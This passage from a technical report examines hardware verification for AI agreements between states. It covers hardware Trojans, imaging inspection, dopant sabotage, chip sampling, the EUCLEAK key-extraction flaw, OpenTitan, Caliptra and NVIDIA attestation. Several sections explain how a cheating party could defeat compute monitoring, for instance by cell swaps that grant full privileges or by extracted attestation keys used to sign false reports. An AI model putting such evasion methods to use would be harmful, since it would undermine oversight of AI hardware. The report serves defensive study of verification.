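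The team found 37 of the 40 alterations, with 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. A person could check that many suspicious images by eye. But all three misses and most of the false alarms came from the newest chip.

The test was also easier than a real inspection in some ways. The red team chose its alterations at random, but a saboteur would choose ones that are hard to see. The inspecting team photographed only the lowest layer, so it would have missed a change confined to the wiring above.

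### Cells that look identical

Puschner and colleagues attributed much of the trouble at 28 nanometres to noisy images and dirt. At that size, a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. They hoped that better microscopes, a clean room and machine learning would help.

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same images to see whether better equipment would be enough. They reduced each type of cell to a map of its vias, combining up to 50 examples to remove noise. Then they compared every pair of cell types with the same width but different functions. A pair's score is the share of vias that match, so a pair with 12 of 16 vias matching scores 0.75.

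Their method found all six replaced cells on every chip, including the three that the blue team had missed. At 28 nanometres it also cut the false alarms for replacements from 343 to 91, but at 65 nanometres it misclassified bright blemishes as vias and raised more than 5,000 false alarms. The images therefore contained enough information to find the missed cells, and the original misses came from the analysis.

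But a cleverer saboteur would have chosen cells that are harder to tell apart. Five pairs at 28 nanometres scored exactly 1, as did one pair each at 90 and 40 nanometres, and the closest pairs at 65 nanometres scored 0.97. Most of these pairs are logical opposites, such as a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it. A sharper image of the same layer would not help this method distinguish the pairs that scored 1, because their via patterns are identical.

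Dorschel and colleagues then used such pairs to design a Trojan for Ibex, an open processor core that OpenTitan also uses. Swapping two cells in the 28-nanometre version, or three in the 65-nanometre one, made the core treat every program as if it had the highest privileges. They confirmed this in simulation but did not manufacture the chip. In a guarantee processor, a change like this could let ordinary software read the secret keys or bypass secure boot, even if the published RTL were flawless.

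Functional tests might well catch a Trojan this crude, because any program that tried to read protected memory would succeed. A Trojan that waited for a secret trigger would be harder to catch with these tests, but it would need many more altered cells.

The designers can fix this with almost no effect on the chip by telling their software not to use the nine cell types in the five identical pairs. When Dorschel and colleagues tried this on their 28-nanometre design, area grew by 0.013%, timing worsened by 0.047% and power use rose by 0.022%. A saboteur could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer look like a cell that belonged there. Two states could write this rule into their joint specification, and anyone with the layout could check that the designer had followed it.

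Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alike cells to become more common in newer generations. This is a reasonable guess, but their evidence comes from only one 28-nanometre library, which is too little to establish a trend.

### Sabotage that leaves every shape unchanged

A factory can also alter a transistor without changing its outline. Factories control how silicon conducts by adding small amounts of other elements, called dopants, which make a region either P-type or N-type. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) showed in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* that swapping the two types in selected transistors could hold a circuit's output constant without changing any wire or outline.

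Researchers tested one Trojan on a design based on the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator encrypts a 128-bit counter with a 128-bit key, and both normally hold random numbers. The Trojan fixed the whole key and all but 32 bits of the counter. The output still passed NIST's statistical tests, and the chip passed its built-in self-test, but only 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible starting states remained, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all. If a guarantee processor generated its attestation key this way, the saboteur could work out the attestation key and sign false reports.

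Becker and colleagues thought changes to a chip's doping would be extremely difficult to detect by imaging. A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues imaged them in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014). They stripped a purpose-built chip down to its contact layer, where the wiring meets the transistors. Under an electron beam, differently doped regions charge differently and appear lighter or darker, which let them distinguish all four combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon. However, the contact layer can need up to 16 times as many images as a metal layer.

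Later work has mostly confirmed both results. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) accepts that imaging can reveal dopant Trojans in theory, but calls it extremely difficult in practice for large, advanced designs. *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware* (2019) describes the method as slow for chips with millions of transistors. *Trojan Awakener* (2021) proposes scanning the chip with a laser, whose reflection depends on the doping, but does not test this on a doctored chip because none was available. Dorschel and colleagues left doping out of their study, partly because they expect it to be expensive and difficult to get uniformly good dopant-sensitive images of a whole chip.

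The 2013 claim still circulates in AI governance. nacicankaya, in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, describes dopant Trojans as nearly impossible to detect even with electron microscopy. This is out of date, because electron microscopes can now show dopant Trojans, but detecting them across a whole accelerator may still be close to impossible.

For a small chip, the published layout could make the search much cheaper by showing inspectors where the random-number generator and key storage are, so they could limit expensive imaging to those areas. A saboteur would know this too and might choose a less obvious target, but would have to find one that was equally useful.

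### Looking inside without destroying the chip

Huang has also developed a way to inspect a chip without destroying it. His method, Infra-Red In-Situ inspection (IRIS), uses short-wave infrared light, which passes through silicon but not metal. Through the back of the chip, a camera can image the pattern in the lowest metal layer, which shows where there are no transistors. It can't show the individual transistors or the wiring above them.

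IRIS can reveal a large block of extra circuitry. Flashbots estimates that a Trojan that waits for a particular 64-bit value would need more than 100 gates, or over 400 transistors, just to recognise its trigger, and IRIS may be able to detect that many. Ordinary testing would then have to catch the Trojans that are always active. But IRIS couldn't be expected to detect a swap of two similar cells or a change of dopant.

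IRIS also conflicts with the physical defences that FlexHEG needs. The camera has to see the bare back of the chip, which a tamper-detecting mesh or a coat of epoxy would cover. Inspectors would therefore have to examine the guarantee processor before it was sealed in its enclosure, and watch it until the seal was in place.

X-ray ptychography uses a computer to reconstruct an image of a chip from the way it scatters a narrow X-ray beam at many overlapping points. In 2024, a team working at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland reported a resolution of 4 nanometres on a commercial chip. Flashbots puts the spacing of the finest wires in today's "2-nanometre" processes at about 20 nanometres, so resolution is no longer the main obstacle. But the sample was a sliver only a few micrometres across, and the method needs a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a building, so it is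 far from a routine test for whole chips.

Another approach is to compare a working chip's electromagnetic emissions with those of a chip known to be good. According to *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026), most such methods still need this trusted reference. Destructive imaging can't easily supply one, because it destroys the chip it inspects.

### How many chips to inspect

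If good images destroy the chip, inspectors can examine only a sample. Say they choose each chip with probability p, and the batch contains n bad chips. Each bad chip escapes with probability 1 − p, and all of them escape with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of sampling at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing about one device in 1,000 as part of their production oversight for FlexHEG. In a footnote, they calculate a 63% chance of catching a batch with 1,000 bad devices. That figure is correct for the chance of sampling at least one bad device, but the footnote mislabels the formula as the chance of sampling none.

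Inspectors may also examine a bad chip and fail to recognise it. If they recognise it with probability d, p becomes pd. The table compares perfect recognition (d = 100%) with d = 50%, the share of replaced cells that the original blue team found at 28 nanometres.

| Bad chips in the batch | Chance of a catch, sampling 1 in 1,000 | Same, if inspectors recognise half | Sample needed for a 95% chance | Same, if inspectors recognise half |
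|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 3% | 6% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.5% | 26% | 52% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 95% | Impossible |

Sampling works well against a large secret training run but gives little protection against a spy, who may need only one doctored chip. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten doctored chips and still have 10,000 chips left to use, the states would have to make about 13,500 and destroy 3,500 of them in testing.

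The columns for imperfect recognition are probably too optimistic. They treat each inspection as an independent chance to find the Trojan, but a saboteur would probably put the same Trojan in every bad chip. If the Trojan consists of cells that look identical to the correct ones, inspectors will miss it however many chips they examine. Sampling more chips is therefore useful only once the designers have excluded the look-alike cells.

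Assigning chips to buyers at random gives some further protection, because someone who had planted a few bad ones couldn't direct them to a chosen data centre. Flashbots proposes this, as do Aarne and Petrie.

Rival states would also have to agree on what counts as proof. Flashbots points out that electron-microscope images are hard to tie to a particular chip, so a dishonest inspector might frame an innocent manufacturer. A guilty state could also dismiss genuine images as forgeries. The simplest solution is probably for the states to select the sample together and stay with it until the imaging is finished.

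### A small chip on an old process

At the speed the blue team achieved on the 28-nanometre test chip, one microscope would need about 30,000 hours, or three and a half years, to photograph the lowest layer of an NVIDIA H100. The H100 covers 814 square millimetres, compared with the 0.962 square millimetres inspected on the test chip, and its smaller features would probably slow the work further. The states could instead inspect a separate guarantee processor, which could be far smaller, and use FlexHEG's Interlock to treat the accelerator as a black box.

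A separate chip can also use an older manufacturing process. SkyWater's 130-nanometre process, which Google helped to open, is the most advanced one that Flashbots lists with an open design kit. Designers who use this kit can publish their layouts, which they can't do on modern processes. The larger features should also be easier to image reliably, although the red-team experiment didn't test any process older than 90 nanometres.

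Inspecting a chip made on an older process would be more reliable but probably not faster, because the same circuit takes up more space. The blue team photographed about 41,000 cells per hour on the 28-nanometre chip and 13,000 on the 90-nanometre one.

Flashbots estimates that making the same chip on an older 130-nanometre process rather than a 28-nanometre one can cost 20 times as much, with power or speed 5 to 10 times worse. The larger features also make it easier for an attacker to probe the circuits or read their electromagnetic emissions, so the enclosure has to provide more of the protection.

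A 130-nanometre guarantee processor probably couldn't encrypt an accelerator's traffic at full speed or redo enough of the accelerator's work for spot checks. It could still hold the keys, check firmware and sign meter readings. Faster chips would have to do the encryption and recomputation, and the states would need a way to check those chips too.

A 28-nanometre process might be a better compromise. Flashbots thinks factories could realistically open some design kits of about that generation, since the technology is old and secrecy no longer gives them much advantage. Until they do, a factory could show the layout and the kit to a few experts, who would confirm that images of the chip match the approved netlist. Under Flashbots' proposal, the factory would choose these experts, but rival states would each want to send their own. The factory wouldn't have to publish anything, but it would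 have to let a foreign government's engineers study files that it normally shows only to customers.

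## OpenTitan and Infineon: whether secrecy protects a security chip

Foreign engineers who study a chip's files to look for sabotage also learn things that could help them attack it. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, this shouldn't matter as long as the keys stay secret. Relying on secret keys is more practical than relying on a secret design because an owner can replace a stolen key fairly quickly, while replacing a design means replacing every device. A thief who extracts one chip's key can impersonate only that chip, whereas a secret about the design is the same in every chip.

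The principle fits physical defences less well. Knowing the algorithm doesn't make a 256-bit key easier to guess, but an attacker who doesn't know where the tamper sensors are may trigger one and lose the device.

How much this protection is worth depends on how many devices the attacker needs to break. Say it takes F hours to work out a secret design, and then m hours to break each device. Breaking N devices takes

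F + N × m hours, or F/N + m hours per device.

Secrecy mainly raises F, the one-time work of developing an attack. Suppose F is two years of work around the clock, or 17,520 hours. A state that wants to falsify reports from 5,000 chips can spread that work across all of them, which adds only 3.5 hours per chip. A spy who wants the model on a single chip has to spend the full 17,520 hours on that chip. Secrecy therefore protects better against the theft of a model than against a large hidden training run.

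### OpenTitan: an open design on sale

OpenTitan is an open-source root of trust, a separate security chip that checks a computer's firmware and protects its cryptographic keys. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that the chip was in Chromebooks on sale, after seven years of development. The first were two versions of a small Dell laptop, according to TechRadar's *Chromebooks and data centers today, Pixel and more tomorrow*. Google expected to deploy the chip in its own data centres later in 2026.

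The Taiwanese company Nuvoton makes this first chip from a design called Earl Grey. According to OpenTitan's timeline, production began in February 2025, and in October 2025 the chip company Rivos announced a root of trust based on a second design, Darjeeling.

lowRISC, a non-profit company that grew out of the University of Cambridge, maintains the project. Gardner (2024) lists Google, Nuvoton, Winbond, Western Digital, Rivos and zeroRISC among its coalition members. A Chinese verifier might not see this group of mostly American and Taiwanese companies as neutral. But the licence lets anyone copy and change the design, so China could build its own version without joining the coalition.

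The project publishes its RTL, firmware, documentation and tests, but not everything in Nuvoton's chip. The layout contains the factory's own cells, and the public files represent some components, such as memory blocks, with simplified models. They also use a simplified model for the analogue block, which supplies the clocks, the electrical noise for random numbers and some of the sensors that detect tampering. A state that wanted to make the chip would need its own versions of these parts, and checking Nuvoton's versions would require an agreement to allow inspection.

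So the best-known open security chip keeps some of its physical defences closed. The reason may be as much commercial as protective, but the result is close to what the counter-argument to Kerckhoffs recommends. The chip's source of randomness is also unpublished, which is awkward because the dopant Trojan described above targeted the same part of a chip.

### What reviewers have found in OpenTitan

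Google reports that more than 40,000 tests run on the design every night and cover over 90% of its code and planned functions. Coverage measures how much of a design the tests exercise, but a test can exercise a circuit that handles secret keys without checking whether an unauthorised program could read them.

Contestants in hardware hacking competitions look for flaws of this kind. In *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions*, Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) describe their work at three events in 2024 and 2025, where contestants received an OpenTitan design with bugs planted by the organisers. One bug left debugging functions switched on in finished products. Others let software read secret keys or skipped a check on the chip's startup memory.

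The team used simulation, formal verification, automated code checks, random testing and a language model. Its tables give 15 distinct bugs as examples, 13 of them under only one technique. The team chose the examples partly to show the techniques' different strengths, so the techniques probably overlap more than this figure suggests. Still, the result is a good reason for rival states to bring different tools to a joint review.

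These results don't show how many flaws the real OpenTitan had, because the organisers inserted the bugs. Outsiders have also examined the unaltered design. *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (2024) cites a formal check of how information flows through the controller for the chip's one-time programmable memory. But neither Google nor Paria and colleagues say how many genuine flaws outsiders found, or how long the project took to repair them. Google says only that the project resolves newly introduced errors quickly.

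An outside body, the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, has also tested the finished silicon. Its *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes tests of engineering samples and production chips against attackers with physical access and advanced equipment. The institute's laboratory site, though not the chip, holds a certificate at EAL 7, the top level of Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products.

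The post does not list the weaknesses the laboratory found or say how serious they were. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* says the work led to several hardening measures that will benefit future chips. The laboratory worked with the design teams from Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton, so a rival state would want to repeat the tests itself. That would be easier than with most chips because the project publishes its catalogue of physical tests as well as the design.

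### EUCLEAK: a flaw that passed about 80 evaluations

Infineon, a German company, is one of the largest makers of secure elements, small chips that store keys and sign messages with them. It supplies a proprietary cryptographic library to run on these chips. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that an attacker who briefly had one of the chips could recover a private signing key by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Thomas Roche works at NinjaLab, a French company that tests secure elements. He demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to websites, and found the same leak in two newer families of Infineon chips.

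| | Roche's figures |
|---|---|
| Age of the flaw | More than 14 years |
| High-level Common Criteria evaluations it passed | About 80 |
| Time needed with the device | A few minutes |
| Computation afterwards | About 24 hours, or under one hour with more engineering |
| Cost of equipment | About €10,000, including a computer |
| Length of the research project | Two years, with long pauses |

Roche used a more expensive oscilloscope for the YubiKey, which added about €30,000 to the cost, but he is confident that the cheaper one would have been enough. The attacker also has to open the device's plastic case, and then repackage it to keep the owner from noticing. In many cases the attacker needs the owner's password or PIN. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) therefore rated the flaw's severity as moderate, at 4.9 out of 10, and both Yubico and Roche advised people to keep using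 their keys.

The same flaw would be much more serious in a chip that verifies an AI agreement. Yubico rated the flaw on the assumption that an attacker must obtain somebody else's device. In an agreement between states, the prover owns the chips and can keep them in a laboratory for months. Yubico also warned that an attacker who recovered a YubiKey's attestation key could make a fraudulent device that passed as genuine. A state that recovered the same kind of key from a guarantee processor could have an ordinary computer sign false meter readings. The main remaining defence would then be the enclosure, which the state would have to open without leaving marks.

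Infineon's library was closed to the public but not to everyone. At this level, Common Criteria requires the vendor to show its source code to an accredited laboratory, so EUCLEAK is mainly evidence about inspection by agreement. Suppose each of the 80 evaluations had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw. The chance that all of them would miss it is

0.95^80 ≈ 1.7%.

Either each evaluation had a very small chance of success, or the evaluations weren't independent. Both are plausible. Laboratories follow similar methods, and a new evaluation of an updated chip can build on the previous one. Two rival states that rely on inspectors should therefore choose people with different training and let them start from scratch, because adding inspectors who miss the same flaws would help very little.

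An earlier failure of this kind came to light in 2017, when researchers reported that Infineon's library generated weak keys for RSA, another widely used type of cryptography. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* says that the faulty function had gone through thorough reviews and that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) had certified it. In 2021 NinjaLab recovered keys from another vendor's chip, an older model by the Dutch company NXP that Google used in its first Titan security key, though that attack needed about ten hours with the device.

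### How fair the comparison is

OpenTitan, the open chip, has been in Chromebooks only since March 2026, so a clean record so far would be weak evidence that it has no flaw like the one in Infineon's closed chip. A flaw that stayed hidden as long as Infineon's might not be found until 2040.

The products also attract different attackers. Infineon's chips are in passports, payment cards and cryptocurrency wallets, so criminals and professional testers have reason to study them. Few people have a similar reason to break the security chip in a school laptop. People find more flaws in chips that more people study, so OpenTitan could have a longer public list of bugs than a worse chip that outsiders aren't allowed to examine.

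EUCLEAK shows that secrecy didn't keep out a small team with modest equipment. Secrecy did slow Roche down, because he spent much of his effort working out how the closed library behaved. He first concluded that the attack didn't work and closed the project in 2023, then returned to it early in 2024. A published library would have saved time for him, but also for a thief.

It is less clear whether publication would have exposed the flaw years earlier. STMicroelectronics, a competitor, says its certified products perform the relevant calculation more safely, so at least some engineers knew how to avoid the problem. But Roche quotes a 2020 academic paper about LibreSSL, an open-source library that used the same textbook algorithm as Infineon. The researchers could read the code, yet they considered the algorithm safe in that context because nobody had published an attack on it.

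### When publication helps the defender more

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in 2002 that under ideal conditions openness helps attackers and defenders equally. Suppose testers have spent t hours searching a large system, and the rate at which people find new flaws has fallen to K/t per hour, where K is a constant. Closing the design makes everyone's search λ times slower. The testers' t hours are then worth only t/λ, so more flaws remain, but the attacker also searches λ times more slowly:

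(1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t.

The two effects cancel, and the attacker finds flaws at the same rate as before.

The defender was better off in Infineon's case, because Infineon's own staff and the evaluators could read the source code and secrecy slowed only outsiders. The attacker's rate was therefore K/(λt). If publication raises the total hours of testing from t to T, the attacker's rate becomes K/T, so publication improves security only if T is greater than λt. If an attacker works five times faster with the source code (λ = 5), publication must raise the total amount of useful testing more than fivefold.

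λ may well be large against a criminal. It is probably much smaller against a rival state, the attacker that most worries the verifier, because a state can get around secrecy by buying the chips, hiring people as skilled as Roche or stealing the files.

T is harder to estimate. Google counts more than 275 contributors to OpenTitan's code, and the competitions have brought in university teams with commercial testing tools. But most contributors are presumably building the chip rather than attacking it. Publishing a design doesn't guarantee that anyone competent will review it, so states that want the benefit would have to pay for reviewers, prizes and laboratory time.

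Openness does help attackers choose targets faster, because published RTL shows which circuits handle keys and which signals protect them. Paria and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, examine selected parts of the design and suggest likely bugs, which they treated as guesses until other tools confirmed them. Newer models should do this better, and attackers can also run them on the published files.

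But RTL does not show where those circuits sit on the silicon. Fraunhofer AISEC still had to locate OpenTitan's security-critical parts on the chip before testing them. This is another reason to show the layout only to inspectors, although a well-equipped attacker can do the same search.

The best time for open review is before the factory makes the masks, when engineers can still fix a flaw by editing a file and so keep attackers from using it. After manufacture, the owners can no longer change the circuits, but attackers can keep using the published design for as long as the chips are in service. The states should therefore leave enough time between the review and mask-making to act on the results.

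### One flaw in many products

If several manufacturers build from one reference implementation, a flaw in it affects all of them. lowRISC's *OpenTitan ships in Chromebooks* mentions that OpenTitan's components are already reused in Caliptra, an open root of trust for data-centre chips. A flaw in a shared international design would reach both rivals' data centres.

Closed components spread in the same way. According to Yubico's *Infineon RSA Key Generation Issue*, the earlier flaw affected security chips in millions of computers, along with smart cards and tokens from multiple vendors. EUCLEAK also affected the iShield Key from Yubico's competitor Swissbit, as Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) confirms. The risk comes from reusing components, whether open or closed, though openness encourages reuse. But openness also makes it easier to find out who is exposed, because anyone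 can search published designs for the faulty component, while customers of a closed supplier have to wait for a warning.

The usual way to keep one flaw from affecting every chip is to use different implementations. STMicroelectronics' chips were not vulnerable to EUCLEAK because its engineers had written the calculation differently, and Yubico's newer keys were not vulnerable because Yubico had replaced Infineon's library with its own. Aarne and Petrie's redundant guarantee processors apply the same idea within one device, with each bloc supplying its own chip.

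This works only if the implementations differ. If both blocs copy the same published RTL, any bug in it will be in both processors, and both will give the same wrong answer. Each bloc could instead write its own version and test it against the reference implementation. That would cost more, and independent teams can still choose the same weak algorithm, as the LibreSSL example suggests.

### Repairing chips already in use

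Yubico doesn't allow firmware updates on its keys, because it believes an update could introduce new vulnerabilities. Keys sold with the old firmware will therefore always have the flaw, and Yubico decided against a replacement programme. By contrast, heise online's *EUCLEAK* reported that the BSI had issued new certificates for three of Infineon's security chips for computers with corrected software. A BSI spokesperson said that some products can receive updates, while others may have to be handled through risk management.

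In *EUCLEAK*, a conference talk given six months after publication, Roche (2025) reported corrected libraries for Infineon's newer chip families. He knew of none for the oldest family, which includes the chip in the YubiKey 5. He also said Infineon had made no public statement, but the company had published an account of the earlier RSA flaw in *Information on software update of RSA key generation function*.

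Updatable firmware would let states repair most software flaws in a guarantee processor. Updates can also work around some hardware flaws, for instance by switching off a faulty feature, but Paria and colleagues note that others require a redesign. If a flaw exposes attestation keys, an update may come too late, since the prover could have copied the keys before installing it. The chip would then need new keys, and the verifier would need a way to confirm that they went to a real chip.

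OpenTitan lets a buyer take ownership of the chip and control its firmware updates without a second party's signature. This suits a company that doesn't want to depend on its supplier. In an agreement between states, the owner is the prover, and it could install firmware that produces false reports. The verifier would have to rely on attestation to reveal the change, or the states would have to require both parties to sign updates.

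### Who hears about a flaw first

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells the vendor about a flaw privately and publishes it later, so that users can get a fix before attackers learn of it. Roche told Infineon, Yubico and the French and German cybersecurity agencies about EUCLEAK on 19 April 2024. Infineon told him on 26 July, 98 days later, that it had a working patch. He published on 3 September, 137 days after first reporting the flaw. As far as NinjaLab knew, the patch hadn't passed a Common Criteria evaluation by then.

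Publication then made the attack easier for others to study. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela 2025) describes a request that NCC Group, a security company, received in late 2024 to reproduce EUCLEAK. Such work helps defenders check their own products, but attackers can read the same report. Roche's schedule had at least allowed Yubico to start selling unaffected keys in May, which was easier because the company was already replacing the library when he called.

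Two governments knew about the flaw for four and a half months before the public did. Giving governments early notice is normal when everyone wants the flaw repaired. Under an agreement between rivals, a state that learned of a flaw first could use it to falsify its own reports until the other side found out. The researcher, or an international body, should therefore tell both states at the same time, and the agreement should set a deadline for publication.

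No disclosure rule can force a state to reveal what its own laboratories find. lowRISC says its reporting duties under EU rules focus on vulnerabilities in its published designs that attackers are actively exploiting, but someone has to notice the attack first. A state that finds a flaw in a shared design has some reason to report it, because its rival may have found the same flaw. But a state that plans to cheat may prefer to keep the flaw secret.

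### Making the sensors different in every device

States can reduce the conflict between Kerckhoffs's principle and physical defences by varying the defences from one device to the next. They would publish how the sensors work and the rules for placing them, but keep the exact positions in each device secret. The positions would then act somewhat like a key. An attacker who took one device apart would learn the method but not the positions in the next device, so the variation would raise m, the cost of each attack, as well as F.

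Unlike a cryptographic key, a sensor has a physical location that an attacker may be able to find by scanning the device. Whoever makes the varied casings may also keep a list of the sensor positions. Inspectors could no longer compare every casing with a single reference image and would have to check that each one followed the published rules.

The method suits an enclosure better than a chip, because the wires or conductive mesh in an enclosure could follow a different path in every device. A factory prints every copy of a chip from the same masks, so the sensors built into the silicon are in the same place in every copy. Each chip could still vary which sensors it uses or how sensitive they are, with settings that it generates after manufacture.

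## Caliptra and NVIDIA: which parts chip vendors publish

OpenTitan is a separate chip, which a computer maker can put on a circuit board beside another company's processor. A root of trust for an AI accelerator's own firmware works best inside the accelerator, and only the vendor can put it there. Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust built into a chip in this way. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched it in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, in which data-centre companies share hardware designs. The CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation project, now hosts the source code.

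CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* describes a block that gives the surrounding processor an identity, measured boot and attestation. The project publishes the specification, RTL, boot ROM and firmware. NVIDIA helps run the project but keeps its own accelerators' firmware closed, so its products are a good guide to what a vendor will and won't publish.

### How a chip with Caliptra starts up

Caliptra follows an industry standard called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), which gives each layer of firmware its own key. In outline:

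1. Permanent code inside Caliptra runs first. It reads a secret number unique to the chip and derives a key pair from it, which serves as the chip's lifelong identity. The vendor issues a certificate for the public key.
2. The code mixes in a second random number, which the chip's owner can set, and derives a second identity.
3. The surrounding chip hands over Caliptra's firmware. The permanent code checks the signatures on it, hashes the first part and derives a key pair for that part.
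4. The first part hashes the main firmware and derives a key pair for it in the same way.
5. The main firmware collects hashes of the other firmware on the chip and signs them when a verifier asks.

In simplified form, the derivation in steps 3 and 4 is

new secret = HMAC(old secret, hash of the next firmware),

where HMAC is a standard way of hashing data together with a key. Altered firmware produces a different secret, so it never receives the approved version's key. Each layer also signs a certificate for the next layer's public key. A verifier can follow these certificates from the vendor down to the firmware that is running.

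The owner's random number in step 2 partly addresses Flashbots' worry that a factory could keep copies of the secrets it loads into chips. Someone with a copy of the factory's secret still couldn't work out the keys that depend on the owner's number. But they could sign a certificate for a false second identity, so inspectors would have to be present when the owner sets the number and record the resulting public key themselves.

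Caliptra does no metering. It can attest the firmware of a meter elsewhere on the chip, but someone would have to design the meter.

### Vendor keys and owner keys

Every Caliptra firmware image needs the vendor's signature. The owner can make the chip require the owner's signature too, so that neither party can install firmware without the other's approval. Caliptra therefore comes closer to the joint approval that two rival states would need than OpenTitan does, because OpenTitan lets a buyer control updates alone.

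Whether this helps depends on who owns the chips. Suppose an American vendor sells accelerators to a Chinese data centre, and the US government wants to check how the data centre uses them. The American vendor holds one key and the Chinese owner holds the other, so each country can block an update. If China wants to check an American data centre, American companies hold both keys. To block an update, China would have to hold the owner's key for chips it doesn't own, or the designers would have to add a third signature.

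Joint control of updates also leaves the vendor in sole charge of the certificates in step 1, so the vendor could still certify a fake chip as genuine.

### Newer versions, audits and products

Version 2 gives Caliptra a larger role in starting the surrounding chip. The CHIPS Alliance lists ownership transfer and streaming boot among the additions. Streaming boot lets a damaged chip recover by receiving its firmware from outside. Version 2.1 also includes signature and key-exchange methods that should withstand quantum computers, and Microsoft says their circuits have countermeasures against side channels, the kind of leak behind EUCLEAK. Both protections suit an agreement between states, because the chips might stay in service for many years in buildings that the prover controls.

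The security company NCC Group reviewed an early version of Caliptra, 0.9, for Microsoft in 2023 and published a report. A review of the shared source doesn't cover the chips that vendors build from it. Each vendor supplies its own layout, storage for the secret number and source of electrical noise for random numbers, and can make mistakes when connecting Caliptra to the rest of the chip. Chip makers may also modify the design, as Dark Reading's *Chip giants finalize spec to bake security into silicon* points out, and the licence doesn't oblige them to publish their changes. A verifier who has read all the public source would therefore still need the vendor's final version.

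It is harder to establish which finished products contain Caliptra. ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* reports that cloud providers are increasingly embedding it. But NVIDIA's description of attestation on its newest accelerators mentions an "NVIDIA root of trust", not Caliptra. Those accelerators may still contain Caliptra, but a verifier can't assume that an accelerator does just because its vendor belongs to the project.

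### Why competitors shared it

The large cloud companies seem to have started this. After talking to engineers at the 2022 launch, chip analysts at SemiAnalysis thought Microsoft and Google had wanted different forms of root of trust. In *Caliptra*, SemiAnalysis also predicted that both would require a Caliptra-based design in every processor, networking chip and storage controller they bought for their data centres. It inferred this from conversations, not from a published purchasing rule.

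Suppliers would prefer one shared design. If six chip vendors each sold to two cloud companies with different requirements, they would have to build and test 12 combinations in total. A shared design would reduce that to six, and the vendors could split the cost of developing that design.

Cloud companies also benefit, because they can check the processors, network cards and drives they buy from many suppliers in roughly the same way. Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* argues that customers who run confidential workloads need consistent, transparent security mechanisms.

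Vendors give up little by sharing Caliptra, since few customers choose an accelerator for its start-up code. According to the CHIPS Alliance's specification, Caliptra's processor is also expected to be idle most of the time and use very little energy. Intel, however, treated its root of trust as a selling point. It stayed out of Caliptra at first and promoted its own security technology, according to Dark Reading.

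The founders have kept control of the project. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a conference presentation, explains that anyone may use the design or contribute to it, but AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA make up the technical committee, which decides major issues by a three-quarters vote. Any three of these American companies can therefore overrule the fourth. ABI Research's list of core members of the wider CHIPS Alliance includes Futurewei, Huawei's American research company, and VeriSilicon, which has its headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese engineers can read and copy Caliptra, and probably contribute to it, but no Chinese company has a vote on what goes into it.

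A rival state can't easily copy the cloud companies' method, because it relied on their influence as customers. China might once have had similar influence over NVIDIA, but in August 2026 the company described its sales to Chinese data centres as near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

### NVIDIA's attestation chain

NVIDIA announced its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and now offers it free to data centres that use its chips. An agent, a small program on each server, reports the accelerators' power use, temperature, workload and errors to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. On the newest chips it also checks the firmware. The chain works like this, as NVIDIA describes it:

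1. The agent uses NVIDIA's Attestation SDK, a set of software tools, to request measurements from the accelerator.
2. The accelerator signs them with a key whose certificate leads back to NVIDIA.
3. The agent sends the signed measurements to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service.
4. That service compares them with reference manifests, lists of expected values that NVIDIA generates when it builds the firmware.
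5. It returns a pass or a fail, which appears on the operator's dashboard.

NVIDIA has opened some of these layers and kept others closed.

| Layer | What it does | Open or closed |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence agent | Collects data on the operator's server and sends it to NVIDIA | Open source |
| GPUd | Checks the health of the accelerators | Open source |
| Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) | Reads power, temperature and utilisation | Open source according to NVIDIA, but its packages appear to include a proprietary component |
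| Attestation SDK | Requests the signed measurements | Open source |
| Accelerator firmware | Controls the accelerator and takes part in measuring it | Closed |
| On-chip key and root of trust | Signs the measurements | Key secret by necessity; surrounding design closed |
| Reference manifests | List the values that approved firmware should produce | Values available; firmware source closed |
| Remote attestation service | Compares measurements with the manifests | Closed, and NVIDIA runs it |
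| Fleet Intelligence client | Lets the operator retrieve results | Open source |

DCGM supplies utilisation figures that a meter would need, but it may include a proprietary component. An auditor should find out which readings pass through that component before treating the whole monitoring layer as open.

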